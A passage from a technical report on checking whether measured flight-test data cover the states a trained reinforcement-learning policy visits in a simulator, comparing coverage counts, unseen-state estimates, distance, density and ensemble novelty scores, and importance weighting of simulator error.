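These criteria all compare tests with the ranges of states and actions that the policy explored during training. A finished policy usually visits fewer states than it tried while learning, so the criteria can show gaps that no longer matter. To assess validation data, an analyst can keep the counting rules but should replace the training ranges with the states and actions the finished policy visits, and the tests with the live points. State-action coverage is then the most useful of these criteria, because simulator error depends on both the state and the action.

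For states with too many dimensions to divide into cells, Kusari (2020) proposed an earlier measure in *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It uses t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional points on a flat map and keeps similar ones close together, and defines coverage as the share of the map's squares that contain at least one state. Kusari called this "pseudo-coverage" because a higher figure is better but doesn't equal the true coverage. The map extends only as far as the states collected so far, so it leaves out any region that no run has reached.

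### Visited cells that the simulated runs missed

The list of visited cells comes from a finite number of simulated runs, or rollouts, and may be incomplete. Ecologists have a similar problem when they want to know how many species a survey has missed. The Good–Turing estimate of the share of visits that fall in cells not yet seen is

(number of cells visited exactly once) / (number of visits).

The estimate works because removing one visit from the sample leaves its cell with no visits only if that cell was visited exactly once. The share of visits for which this happens is therefore close to the chance that a new visit lands in a cell the sample doesn't include. If 1,000 independent visits include 12 cells visited once, the estimate is 1.2%.

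But visits within a rollout are far from independent, because an aircraft in cell D is likely to be in cell D a moment later. Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, show how large the resulting error can be. They consider a system with a very large number of equally likely states, which moves with a small probability p at each step and otherwise stays where it is. Most of the states it visits are counted several times in a row, so few have a count of one. The Good–Turing estimate of the unseen share is therefore at most p on average, even if the true share is above 75%, and a longer run doesn't necessarily help.

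Their correction hides a window of neighbouring visits instead of a single one. The window has to be long enough that the system's state at the end depends little on its state at the start. If the rollouts are independent, an analyst can also hide one whole rollout at a time and count its visits to cells that no other rollout reached. If 3 of 100 ten-step rollouts each spend two steps in such cells, the estimate is 6 visits out of 1,000, or 0.6%.

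Chao1, another estimate from ecology, concerns the number of unseen cells instead of how often the policy visits them:

Ŝ = S + f₁² / (2f₂),

where S is the number of cells seen, and f₁ and f₂ are the numbers seen exactly once and exactly twice. Venturoli, Savov and colleagues (2026), in *StateCraft*, applied it to recordings they had made to train a simulator of a computer's file manager. The recordings contained 5,615 distinct states, 890 of them visited once and 530 twice. This gives an estimated total of about 6,362, so the recordings had reached about 88% of the states.

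If each of the 586,210 recorded actions counts as one visit, Good–Turing estimates that only 0.15% of visits go to unseen states, while Chao1 estimates that 12% of states are unseen. The two figures differ so much because there are many unseen states, each rarely visited. Venturoli and colleagues warn that dependence between visits limits what Chao1 can show here and how far it applies to all reachable states. In a separate count, groups of twenty runs opened an average of only 9.6% of the folders in their file systems.

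Both estimates should be computed from the policy's visits, not the validation data. No cell in the running example has exactly one live point, so Good–Turing applied to the 200 live points gives zero. That is a reasonable estimate of the chance that another flight test of the same kind would land in a new cell, but the policy still makes 0.15 of its visits to cell F. Neither estimate can detect a state that the policy would reach in reality but that the simulator never produces, such as the stall discussed earlier.

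### Does coverage help to find faults?

Most experiments on situation coverage have measured whether it helps testers find faults in a controller, and the results are discouraging. Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, planted faults in the software of a simple simulated vehicle, then compared tests chosen for situation coverage with tests generated at random. Situation coverage had only "a very slight advantage", though they expected it to be more valuable for more complex and mature software.

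Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, ran a similar comparison in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Their car approached a T-junction, detected another vehicle with a camera and a neural network, and braked if the vehicle was too close. The coverage-based generator gave weather conditions and junction situations that it had used less often a higher chance of coming up next. An earlier study by Tahir and Alexander had found random generation better at revealing three severe faults, so Proma and Alexander tried milder versions, which they expected to favour situation coverage:

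| Fault | Normal value | Earlier study | Milder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence needed to count as a detected vehicle | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Part of the image in which a vehicle triggers braking | 0.02–0.98 | 0.3–0.6 | 0.2–0.8 |
| Distance threshold for braking | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Random generation did better again. The two methods were comparable on the second fault. On the third, the coverage-based tests recorded 27 failures, fewer than when the car had no planted fault. A fault should not make a car safer, so this suggests that results varied widely by chance between runs. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that random generation is superior, but better evidence that situation coverage had no big advantage.

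Systematic testing might improve little on random testing when a fault spans several boxes. Suppose there are 60 boxes and a fault appears in every test that falls in 5 of them. Sixty random tests have only a 0.5% chance of missing the fault, so testing every box once can do little better. If the fault is confined to one box, the chance of missing it rises to 36%, and testing every box once is clearly better. But if the fault depends on something the boxes don't record, such as the direction the lorry comes from, testing every box once doesn't guarantee finding it.

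A larger comparison, *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026), also found that results depended on the task. It compared random testing with five methods of fuzz testing, which generates many varied inputs to provoke failures, on three tasks: a car that must rock its way out of a valley, a two-legged walker, and driving in CARLA. Random testing beat many of the published methods on simple tasks, but guided search mattered more in complex environments. The method that found the most crashes found less varied crashes than methods built for exploration did.

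Higher coverage doesn't always go with finding more crashes. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) presents a fuzz tester that rewards novelty and compares it with two others on five controllers. The new tester found the most crashes on four of them. On the fifth, for a game in which three agents must avoid colliding, it covered 0.059% of the state cells and found 85 crashes, while one of the others covered 0.021% and found about 185. That other tester had concentrated on the edges of the playing area.

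None of this settles whether coverage is useful for validation, because finding faults in a controller differs from checking where a simulator has been compared with reality. A search for faults can succeed with one failure, however many boxes stay empty, but validation has to report the empty boxes. Sixty random tests of 60 boxes leave about 36% of them empty on average, so the simulator would be unchecked in more than a third of situations. Proma and Alexander report that in both earlier York studies, coverage-based generation reached more of the situation space than random generation in the same computing time. That advantage would matter more in flight tests, where every live point is expensive.

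### Does coverage predict where errors are?

A more relevant test is whether errors are more common in combinations without data. Most of the available evidence comes from image classifiers. Lanus and Freeman describe a model trained to recognise aircraft in images of Southern California. It did worse on images of Northern California, but a model trained on the northern images did not do worse on the southern ones. The northern images covered 10% more of the two-way combinations in the southern images than vice versa.

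Cody and colleagues trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and tested it on 10,000 digits at each of six rotation angles. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how bright it is, and its place on a map made by a second network that compresses images. An image counted as covered if all six pairs of its factor values appeared in the training digits. At 15 degrees, the network classified 96% of covered images correctly and 81% of the others. At 45 degrees, the figures were 49% and 18%.

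The same experiment shows why it helps to weight combinations by how often they occur. As the rotation increased from 15 to 90 degrees, overall accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. The share of the rotated digits' combinations that were absent from the upright digits rose only from 7% to 9%, but the share of images containing at least one such combination rose from 1.6% to 31.5%. A visit-weighted figure for a policy is closer to the share of images.

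Coverage did not guarantee accuracy. When digits were rotated by 90 degrees, the network classified only 21% of the covered images correctly, because the four factors didn't capture most of how rotation changes a digit. In initial experiments without the map factor, coverage and error were not correlated.

Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification*, looked for a more general pattern in six public data sets, including wines, rice grains and tumours. They trained three kinds of classifier on ten random splits of each data set, with continuous features cut into five bins, and compared the set difference for correctly classified test items with that for misclassified ones. They also tried three methods of metric learning, which transforms the features so that items from different classes lie further apart.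 At least one of the three widened the gap between the two groups in 10 of 18 comparisons, and did at least as well as the original features in 15. On the rice data, every method narrowed the gap.

Their results are weaker evidence about prediction than they seem, because they measure the share of training combinations absent from each group of test items, which depends on the group's size. A small group contains fewer combinations than a large one, and an accurate classifier makes few errors, so the misclassified and correctly classified groups would differ even if errors were random. The only near-zero difference came from a classifier that was right 48% of the time, so its two groups were almost equal in size. The metric learning also used all the data, including the correct answers for the test items, which are not available before a real test.

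Results for classifiers may also not fully apply to simulators. A classifier learns from its training data, so it can be expected to do worse where those data are missing. A simulator does not learn from its validation data, so one based on well-understood physics could be accurate in cells that nobody has tested. Still, errors tend to remain where no measurements reveal them. The error in an empty cell is unknown, and whether it is likely to be large depends on the simulator.

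### Choosing factors and cell sizes

Coverage figures depend on how the analyst divides the states into cells, even when the data stay the same. If the running example combined medium and fast flight into one class, the four live points from cell E would share a cell with the visits to cell F. All four resulting cells would contain data, so cell coverage and visit-weighted coverage would both be 100%. If the analyst split each of the original six cells into ten, cell E's four points could fill at most four of its ten parts, and cell coverage could be no higher than 44 out of 60, or 73%.

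Published figures depend just as strongly on cell size. *Curiosity-Driven Testing* reports that the same tests of an aircraft collision-avoidance system covered 11% of the cells with each dimension cut into 5 bins, 1.2% with 10 bins, and about six millionths with 100. A coverage percentage is therefore meaningless without the list of factors and the cell boundaries, and engineers should fix both before they see the results.

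Cell boundaries should be set so that there is reason to expect similar simulator error within each cell. Alexander and colleagues suggest basing classes on what has caused trouble in the past, or on an abstract model of the system. For an aircraft, a boundary at the angle where airflow starts to separate from the wing is better than one at a round number of degrees.

Experiments can help choose the factors. Lanus and Freeman describe a method that leaves one combination out of the training data, retrains the model from scratch, and checks whether it does worse on that combination. For a model that finds aircraft in satellite images, the image resolution, landscape type and hour of day affected both precision and recall, the season affected only recall, and the maximum viewing angle affected neither. A simulator that wasn't learned from data can't be retrained this way, but engineers can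 check which factors the measured simulator error varies with, as long as they recorded and varied those factors in the live tests.

The number of cells grows quickly with the number of state variables. Ten variables with five classes each make 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, cells, and 200 live points can fill at most 0.002% of them. Counting only the cells the policy visits lowers the total, but it can still be far more than 200. Counting pairs of variables is more manageable. Ten variables form 45 pairs with 25 class combinations each, or 1,125 combinations in total, and each live point covers 45 of them. However, pair counts don't show gaps in combinations of three or more variables.

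Cells also have sharp boundaries. A live point just below the boundary between medium and fast flight counts as full evidence about a state at the far end of its own cell, but as no evidence about a state just above the boundary. Distance-based measures avoid this, but they require defining what makes two states close.

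## How can one tell that a visited state is unlike the validation data?

A novelty score measures how different a state is from the live points, instead of sorting states into cells. The score can be based on the state's distance from those points, how densely they lie around it, or the output of neural networks trained on them.

Measuring distances in the running example requires giving each cell a position. Suppose that slow, medium and fast mean 40, 60 and 80 metres per second, that low and high angles of attack mean 4 and 14 degrees, and that every live point and every visit lies at the centre of its cell. Rescaling both variables to run from 0 to 1 puts cell A at (0, 0), cell E at (0.5, 1) and cell F at (1, 1).

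### Inside or outside the hull

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. In 2010, Hemez, Atamturktur and Unal proposed measuring coverage as the volume of the hull around the validation experiments divided by the volume of the envelope. For a policy, the natural equivalent is the share of visited states that fall inside the hull.

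In the running example, the hull around the live points fills 75% of the rectangle between the outermost cell centres. It contains cells A to E, which receive 85% of the policy's visits, but not cell F.

A hull can enclose a large hole. If all 200 live points came from the four corner cells, A, C, D and F, the hull would fill the rectangle and coverage would be 100%, even though cells B and E, with 0.40 of the visits, would have no data. Egeberg (2014), in *Optimal Design of Validation Experiments*, ran into this problem with a simulation of how an aluminium alloy deforms. An algorithm chose the settings for ten successive batches of experiments, and hull coverage did not change between the fifth batch and the ninth because every new experiment fell inside the existing hull.

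The hull is appealing because it distinguishes interpolation (predicting between measurements) from extrapolation (predicting beyond them). But Egeberg notes that this distinction assumes the physics stays the same inside the hull. If the airflow over the wing starts to separate at 10 degrees, a state at 11 degrees lies between live points at 4 and 14 degrees, but the points at 4 degrees are poor evidence about it.

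Hulls also work badly with many variables, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its edges. Egeberg spread 100 experiments across the range of every variable and repeated this 50 times. On average, the hull filled only 2.5% of the envelope with eight variables and 0.3% with ten, so a hull test would flag most of the envelope as new even though the experiments were well spread.

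Provost, Weeks and colleagues (2022) avoid this problem by taking the variables five at a time in *Elements of a Mathematical Framework for Model Validation Levels*, an early version of the defence framework mentioned above. They calculate the hull's share of the volume for each set of five, take the fifth root, and average the results. Taking the root makes the coverage look much better. For example, a hull that fills 10% of a five-variable space scores 63%. Sets of five can also miss a gap that involves six variables, just as counts of pairs can miss one that involves three.

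### Distance to the nearest measurement

A nearest-neighbour measure lays a grid of points over the envelope and averages the distance from each grid point to the closest validation experiment. This reveals holes inside the hull, but it treats a grid point between two experiments the same as one equally far outside them all. Atamturktur and colleagues correct this with their extrapolation penalty, the term h(i) below:

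m = (1/g) Σᵢ [ d(i) + h(i) ],

coverage = 1/m − 1/m_max,

where g is the number of grid points, d(i) is the distance from grid point i to the nearest experiment, and h(i) is its distance to the hull, which is zero for points inside. The constant m_max is the value of m for the worst possible design, a single experiment in one corner. With two variables scaled from 0 to 1, it is about 1.53. Coverage starts at zero for that design and has no upper limit.

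The metric is designed to meet four criteria that earlier metrics met only in part. One of these earlier metrics, from Stull and colleagues, measures how much of the envelope is filled by boxes drawn around each experiment.

| Criterion | Hull | Boxes | Nearest neighbour | Modified nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An experiment at a new setting raises coverage | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
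| Clustered experiments score lower than spread-out ones | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Extrapolation counts as worse than interpolation | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The result doesn't depend on expert opinion | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The boxes fail the last criterion because an expert has to choose their size. In the alloy study, boxes spanning 45% of each variable's range gave perfect coverage after six batches, while boxes spanning 25% gave only 80% after all ten. The modified metric rose with every batch, but it also requires judgement, since someone has to choose the variables, the envelope and the scaling.

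If the grid is the six cells of the running example, only cell F contributes to m. It is 0.5 from the nearest live points, which are in cell E, and 0.45 from the hull, so m is 0.95/6, or 0.16, and coverage is about 5.7. That number means little on its own. To assess the policy, an analyst can replace the grid with the visited states and report the distances directly. In this example, 15% of visits are half the range of speeds away from the nearest live point.

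Averaging distances can make sparse data look better than it is. Provost and colleagues point out that a simple average-distance score gives the centre of the envelope at least half the maximum score after a single measurement anywhere in the envelope, because no point is further from the centre than half the diagonal. They therefore assign a score of zero beyond that distance and the full score within a much shorter one.

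The distance to the nearest experiment also does not depend on how many experiments were run there, so cell E's four live points count as much as cell B's 80. *Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage for Ordinal Continuous-Valued Attributes* (Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by defining a point as covered if at least k data points lie within a distance ρ of it. The definition was developed for the training data of machine-learning models, but it works equally well for live points. The paper leaves the choice of k and ρ largely to people who know the application, and this choice affects the result. With k = 10 and ρ = 0.4, the covered cells in the running example are A to D, with 60% of the visits. With ρ = 0.5, cell D's 16 live points are also within range of cell E, so E is covered too and the figure rises to 85%.

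### Units and scaling

All these distances depend on how the analyst scales the variables. In the original units, cell F is 10 degrees from cell C and 20 metres per second from cell E, so a program that ignores units would call C its nearest neighbour. After rescaling, F is 1 away from C and 0.5 away from E, so E is nearest. The simulator's mean error is 0.03 in C and 0.20 in E, so anyone who guessed the error in F from its nearest neighbour would get 0.03 before rescaling and 0.20 after.

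Provost and colleagues rescale every variable to run from 0 to 1 so that units don't affect the result, but this makes the result depend on the width of the envelope. If the programme doubled the range of speeds, every difference in speed would count half as much, even though the aircraft and the data would be the same.

Atamturktur and colleagues give influential variables extra weight by stretching their axes, which is sensible if the simulator is right about which variables matter. But a simulator that wrongly leaves out icing doesn't respond to ice, so this scaling would treat icy and dry flights as identical, ignoring the very difference the simulator gets wrong. Scaling each axis by how strongly the measured error varies with that variable would be better, if there are enough live points to estimate this.

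### Density

A density estimate describes how thickly the live points lie around a state. The classic method is a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump on each live point and adds up the bumps:

p̂(x) = (1 / (n·hᵈ)) Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ)/h),

where n is the number of live points, d the number of variables, K the shape of the bump and h its width. With narrow bumps, almost every state between live points looks new. With wide ones, real gaps fill in. The usual bell-shaped bumps never quite reach zero, so even cell F would get a small positive density from its neighbours. The estimate therefore can't show where the support of the validation data ends.

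Kernel estimates need far more data as the number of variables, d, grows. For a smooth density and the best choice of h, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to n^(−4/(4+d)), where n is the number of data points. If we ignore constants, we would need about 2.8 million points with ten variables to match the accuracy that 200 points give with one.

A normalizing flow is a neural network that learns the density instead. As Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, explain, the network is an invertible function f that maps the data onto a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The density of an input x is then

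log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|,

where p_z is the density of the simple distribution. The last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. Training adjusts f to make the density of the training data as high as possible.

Whichever method they use, analysts need a threshold below which a state counts as new. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) describes the common choice of setting it so that, say, 95% of the data distribution lies above it. To do this, an analyst can fit the density to some of the live points, calculate it at the rest, and pick the value that 5% of the calculated densities fall below.

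The held-out points should come from flights that were not used to fit the density. Two measurements a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so if one is used in the fit, the other will look more familiar than any point from a new flight would. The number of held-out flights also limits how precise the threshold can be. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) applies a similar method to the error estimates of a robot simulator and counts whole episodes, not time steps, as the independent units. With nine episodes, the share of new cases inside the limit can be up to ten percentage points above its target even when the method's assumptions hold.

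In the running example, each cell's share of the live points can serve as its density. The shares are 0.08 for cell D, 0.02 for cell E and zero for cell F. A threshold between 0.02 and 0.08 keeps at least 95% of the live points and flags cells E and F as new. These two cells contain 2% of the live points but 40% of the policy's visits.

| Rule for counting a visit as covered | Share of visits covered |
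|---|---|
| Inside the hull | 85% |
| Within 0.5 of at least one live point | 100% |
| Within 0.5 of at least ten live points | 85% |
| Within 0.4 of at least ten live points | 60% |
| Density above the 95% threshold | 60% |

The score should cover actions as well as states. The joint density of a state and an action is

p(s, a) = p(s) · p(a | s),

so it is low if either the state is rare or the action is rare in that state. Suppose again that all 16 live points in cell D come from gentle control movements and the policy makes only sharp ones there. A density over states alone gives cell D 0.08, which is above the threshold. The joint density of cell D with a sharp movement is zero, and no live point shows what the aircraft does after one. The same applies to distances, which should run between state-action pairs. Adding the action variables makes both kinds of score harder to estimate.

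### How density can mislead

Density models sometimes give unfamiliar inputs a higher density than the data they were trained on. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a flow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. In bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher density, new photographs of animals and vehicles averaged 3.46 and the house numbers 2.39. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the model gave a typical house number a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Two other types of density model also gave the house numbers a higher density. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not give the animals and vehicles a higher density.

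The problem persisted even in flows where the suspected cause, the term for stretching and squeezing, was the same for every image. Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024) argue in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* that flows place simple images in regions of high density, and their experiments on five flow designs support this. Treating an image's complexity as a separate variable reduced the problem.

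These experiments all used images, and a flight state contains far fewer numbers than an image, so the effect could be weaker for flight states. But part of the problem arises in any distribution with many variables. In a standard Gaussian with 100 variables, the density is highest at the centre, yet nearly all the data lie about 10 units away from it. If 100 channels of flight data followed such a distribution, a state with every reading exactly average would be scored as the most familiar, even though no flight had come near it. A typicality test avoids this by also flagging unusually high densities.

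Le Lan and Dinh show that ranking states by density has a more basic flaw, which remains even if the density model is perfect. Suppose the density of the live points is 0.010 per metre per second at a speed of 40 metres per second, and 0.015 at 80, so the faster state looks more familiar. An engineer could equally well record the square of the speed, which determines the pressure of the oncoming air. This divides each density by twice the speed, giving 0.000125 at 40 metres per second and 0.000094 at 80. The slower state now looks more familiar, although the flights are the same.

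A suitable change of variables can provably give every point the same density, or rank the points by density in any order. Typicality tests have the same weakness. The probability of a whole region, such as a cell, doesn't depend on the variables. Neither does the ratio of the policy's density to that of the live data at the same point, because the conversion factor cancels. A density score for a single state does depend on the variables, so anyone who reports one should name them and justify the choice.

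### Ensembles and random networks

Another approach is to train several neural networks on the same data to predict what happens next, and see where they disagree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style introduction, gives the usual formula:

u(s, a) = (1/M) Σₘ ‖fₘ(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖²,

where M is the number of networks, fₘ(s, a) is the next state that network m predicts, and μ(s, a) is their average prediction. The networks start from different random weights. Where there are plenty of data, they all have to learn roughly the same answer. Elsewhere nothing forces them to agree, so they tend to spread out.

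However, the networks may also agree on unfamiliar states. For example, at low angles of attack, lift increases almost linearly with the angle. If every network learned that line from flights at low angles and extended it past the angle where the wing stalls, their predictions would agree closely and all be wrong.

In most research on ensembles, the ensemble is itself the simulator. A military flight simulator is more likely to use hand-written physics, so it has no set of models whose predictions can be compared. Analysts could still train a separate ensemble on the live data to predict either the next real state or the simulator's error. Differences among its predictions would show where the live data are too sparse to determine the answer. It is doubtful, however, that 200 live points are enough to train such networks well.

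Random network distillation, which researchers developed to help agents explore, needs no prediction of the next state. It starts with a network g whose weights are random and never change. A second network, ĝ, learns to copy the output of g on the available data. The novelty score is the copying error,

r(s, a) = ‖ĝ(s, a) − g(s, a)‖².

The error should be small on inputs like the training data and larger elsewhere. An advantage is that g is deterministic, so gusts and sensor noise in the next state can't raise the score.

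The score can be too low for new states if ĝ learns to copy g well everywhere, and too high for familiar states if ĝ is too small or trained too briefly. It also depends on how the analyst scales the inputs, just as distance does. Because g has nothing to do with flight, a change in fuel temperature may raise the score as much as a change in angle of attack, even if only the angle affects what the aircraft does next.

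### Do the scores track simulator error?

Most experiments on this question test ensembles in simulated control tasks, where the true next state is easy to obtain. The usual measure is the rank correlation between the score and the error, which is 1 if both put the states in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared six ensemble scores on two simulated robots, a one-legged hopper and a running "half-cheetah". They first tested the learned models on recordings of policies that had not produced the training data. The best score, the standard deviation of the ensemble's combined prediction, had a rank correlation with error of about 0.8 on both robots.

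They also ran a test closer to validating a trained policy. They trained policies inside the learned models with no penalty for uncertainty, selected the ones whose performance the models overestimated most, and replayed their steps in the true environment. On the hopper, the correlation held at 0.79. On the half-cheetah, it fell from 0.82 to 0.61, so the score was less reliable there when policies exploited the model's errors. Two other scores, based on likelihoods, did much worse in this test on the half-cheetah, with correlations of 0.04 and −0.02.

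When the standard deviation was used as an alarm for large errors, a step with an error in the worst 10% had a higher standard deviation than an ordinary step about 90% of the time. But for the worst 1% of errors, the average precision was only 0.25, meaning about three in four alarms were false, averaged over the possible thresholds. That may be acceptable for choosing where to test next, when a false alarm leads to one unnecessary measurement.

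More recent evidence suggests that disagreement ranks errors less accurately as states and actions move away from the training data. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested five versions of a model that predicts the movements of a simulated cheetah from images. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task and 0.03 when they were random. Vakalis then varied the starting states and the later actions separately, and found that moving either away from familiar behaviour made disagreement less informative.

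Singh found the highest correlation, but under easier conditions. The simulator was a released model of a four-legged robot, with a five-member ensemble. Over forecasts of up to 100 steps, the ensemble's disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with error. Errors grow with forecast length, so a step counter would also correlate with them, but disagreement ranked them better. All the recordings showed one gait on flat ground, and the simulator may have been trained on some or all of them, so the result is weak evidence of how well disagreement tracks error in new states.

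| Source | Conditions | Rank correlation of disagreement with error |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Half-cheetah, recordings of other policies | 0.82 |
| Lu and colleagues | Half-cheetah, policies that exploited the model | 0.61 |
| Lu and colleagues | Hopper, recordings of other policies | 0.79 |
| Lu and colleagues | Hopper, policies that exploited the model | 0.79 |
| Vakalis | Cheetah from images, trained policy's actions | 0.68 |
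| Vakalis | Cheetah from images, random actions | 0.03 |
| Singh | Four-legged robot, ordinary walking | 0.90 |

Disagreement fails far from the data, so Vakalis combined it with a measure of distance from the data, giving the two equal weight. On the original family of models, the combination ranked errors slightly better than disagreement alone. Vakalis then applied the same formula, without adjusting it, to two other families, where it did slightly worse than disagreement alone. In one, the correlation with error was 0.78 for disagreement alone, 0.76 for the combination and 0.52 for distance alone. In the other, the figures were 0.42, 0.39 and 0.14.

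Distance can still give a useful warning. In the legged-robot audit described earlier, the policies that kept falling were much further from the training data than the original policy. Distance may distinguish two very different policies even if it is too imprecise to rank individual steps.

### Good ranking, wrong size

Even a score that ranks errors well may badly understate their size. In Singh's study, only 16% of errors were smaller than the disagreement at one step, and only 4.6% over 100 steps. If the disagreement were an accurate standard deviation of a Gaussian error, 68% would be smaller.

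Singh attributes part of this to the ensemble's design. Its five members share 89% of their parameters, so they can differ only in how they process the shared part's output. The software also feeds their average prediction back to all of them at every step, which keeps differences from building up. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the share of errors within one standard deviation over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. Training fully separate networks also helped, but no version closed the gap.

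Multiplying the disagreement by a single constant doesn't solve the problem, because the factor needed was 6.6 at one step and 42 over 368 steps. Singh tried a separate factor for each forecast length. On the released simulator, this brought the share of errors within one standard deviation close to 68%, but large errors were still too common. When Singh trained other models and tested them on episodes left out of training, separate factors worked in only 72 of 180 cases.

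In simulators that work from images, disagreement can fall as the error grows. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (*Biased Dreams*, 2026) studied a type of model that compresses images into an internal state and predicts how that state changes. They ran it for 50 steps on four control tasks, starting from both familiar and unfamiliar states, then took the same actions in the true environment. From unfamiliar states, disagreement started high but soon fell to the level seen in familiar ones, while the predicted body positions drifted further from the true ones.

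The paper's explanation is that the model's predictions are drawn back towards situations common in training, whether or not the real system would go there, though it describes its evidence for this as qualitative. The model also tended to predict more reward than the actions earned, perhaps because the policy was doing well in those common situations. In a comparison model that worked from positions and velocities instead of images, predictions from unfamiliar states became unstable and disagreement stayed high.

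If a simulator steers every run back to familiar states, novelty scores computed on those runs will make the policy appear well covered, even if the real system would have ended up somewhere else. Scores from the first few steps after a real starting state are more trustworthy, because the simulated run has had less time to diverge from what the real system would do.

### Lack of data is not error

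Distance and density scores don't use the simulator's output. Replacing the simulator in the running example with a perfect one, or with one that had the sign of the lift wrong, would not change cell F's distance from the nearest live point. An ensemble trained on the live data uses its own predictions, not the simulator's.

A model's error can therefore be small even on a new state. Lu and colleagues found that their ensemble scores were better at detecting large errors than at detecting points far from the data, partly because the learned models predicted some distant points accurately. Asudeh and colleagues similarly say that poor coverage in training data creates a risk of a poor model but doesn't guarantee one.

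The simulator can also have a large error in a familiar state. Cell E contains live points, so its distance from the data is zero, but the simulator's mean error there is 0.20, the highest in the table. A novelty score would not have detected this error, which the engineers found by measuring it.

The scores can show that the measurements nearest to cell F are half the range of speeds away, which is a good reason to fly in cell F next. Using that distance to put a limit on the simulator's error there would require a further assumption about how quickly the error can change between neighbouring states.

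## How can measured simulator error be reweighted to the visited states?

The engineers have measured the simulator's error in five of the six cells of the running example, but they took most of the measurements where the policy seldom goes. Importance weighting corrects for this by multiplying each measured error by the share of the policy's visits at that state divided by the share of live points there. The average of the weighted errors estimates the simulator's average error over the policy's visits rather than over the test campaign.

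### Deriving the weighted average

Let x stand for a state and action together, d(x) for the share of the policy's visits that fall on x, q(x) for the share of live points expected there, and ε(x) for the simulator's error. By the definition of an expectation, the average error per visit is

E_d[ε] = Σ d(x) · ε(x).

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) doesn't change the sum:

Σ d(x) · ε(x) = Σ q(x) · [d(x)/q(x)] · ε(x) = E_q[w(x) · ε(x)], where w(x) = d(x)/q(x).

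The last expression is an expectation over live points. An analyst with n live points x₁ to xₙ and measured errors e₁ to eₙ can therefore estimate it by

(1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) · eᵢ.

The derivation makes three assumptions. First, a given state and action must have the same expected error whether a test pilot or the policy brings the aircraft there, which is the condition that defines covariate shift. Second, the density of the live points, q(x), must be above zero wherever the policy goes, because the derivation divides by it. Third, the analyst must know the weights or estimate them well. Under these assumptions the weighted average is unbiased, as *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) states for squared prediction error.

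| Cell | Share of live points, q | Share of visits, d | Weight, d/q | Mean error | Contribution, d × error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.006 |
| D | 0.08 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| E | 0.02 | 0.25 | 12.5 | 0.20 | 0.050 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.85 | | | 0.080 |

The weighted error is 0.080, 2.5 times the plain average of 0.032. When states are grouped into cells, the calculation reduces to the visit-weighted sum used earlier in the simulation lemma. Both count cell F's unknown error as zero. The weighted form is more useful for continuous states, where no two points are exactly alike and there are no cell averages to combine.

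Reweighting changes the plain average only because the simulator's error varies between cells. In the example, each live point in cell E has 75 times the weight of one in cell A, and the four points in E contribute 0.050 of the 0.080 total.

### Estimating the weights

The most obvious method is to estimate the two densities separately and divide one by the other. Visits are easy to sample by running the simulator, but there are few live points, and their density is in the denominator. If the engineers drew 200 points at random, each with a 2% chance of landing in cell E, they could easily get two or six in that cell instead of the expected four. The estimated weight would be 25 with two points and 8.3 with six.

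With cell counts, this error partly cancels, because each point gets a higher weight when its cell happens to contain fewer points. It doesn't cancel when the weights come from a smoothed density estimate, which also has the difficulties with many variables described earlier.

A classifier can replace both density estimates. The analyst mixes the simulated visits with the live points, labels each by its origin, and trains a classifier to predict the label. If there are N visits and n live points, Bayes' rule gives

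w(x) = (n/N) · p(visit | x) / p(live | x).

Suppose there are 2,000 simulated visits, so 500 fall in cell E alongside its four live points. A perfect classifier would give a point in E a probability of 500/504, or 0.992, of being a visit. The odds are 125 to 1, and multiplying them by 200/2,000 gives the weight of 12.5. If the classifier gave a probability of 0.995 instead, the weight would be about 20. The classifier's probabilities therefore have to be accurate even when they are very close to 1, and a high rate of correct labels doesn't show that they have this accuracy.

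Direct ratio fitting skips the classification and searches for the weight function itself. One version chooses w to minimise

½ E_q[w(x)²] − E_d[w(x)],

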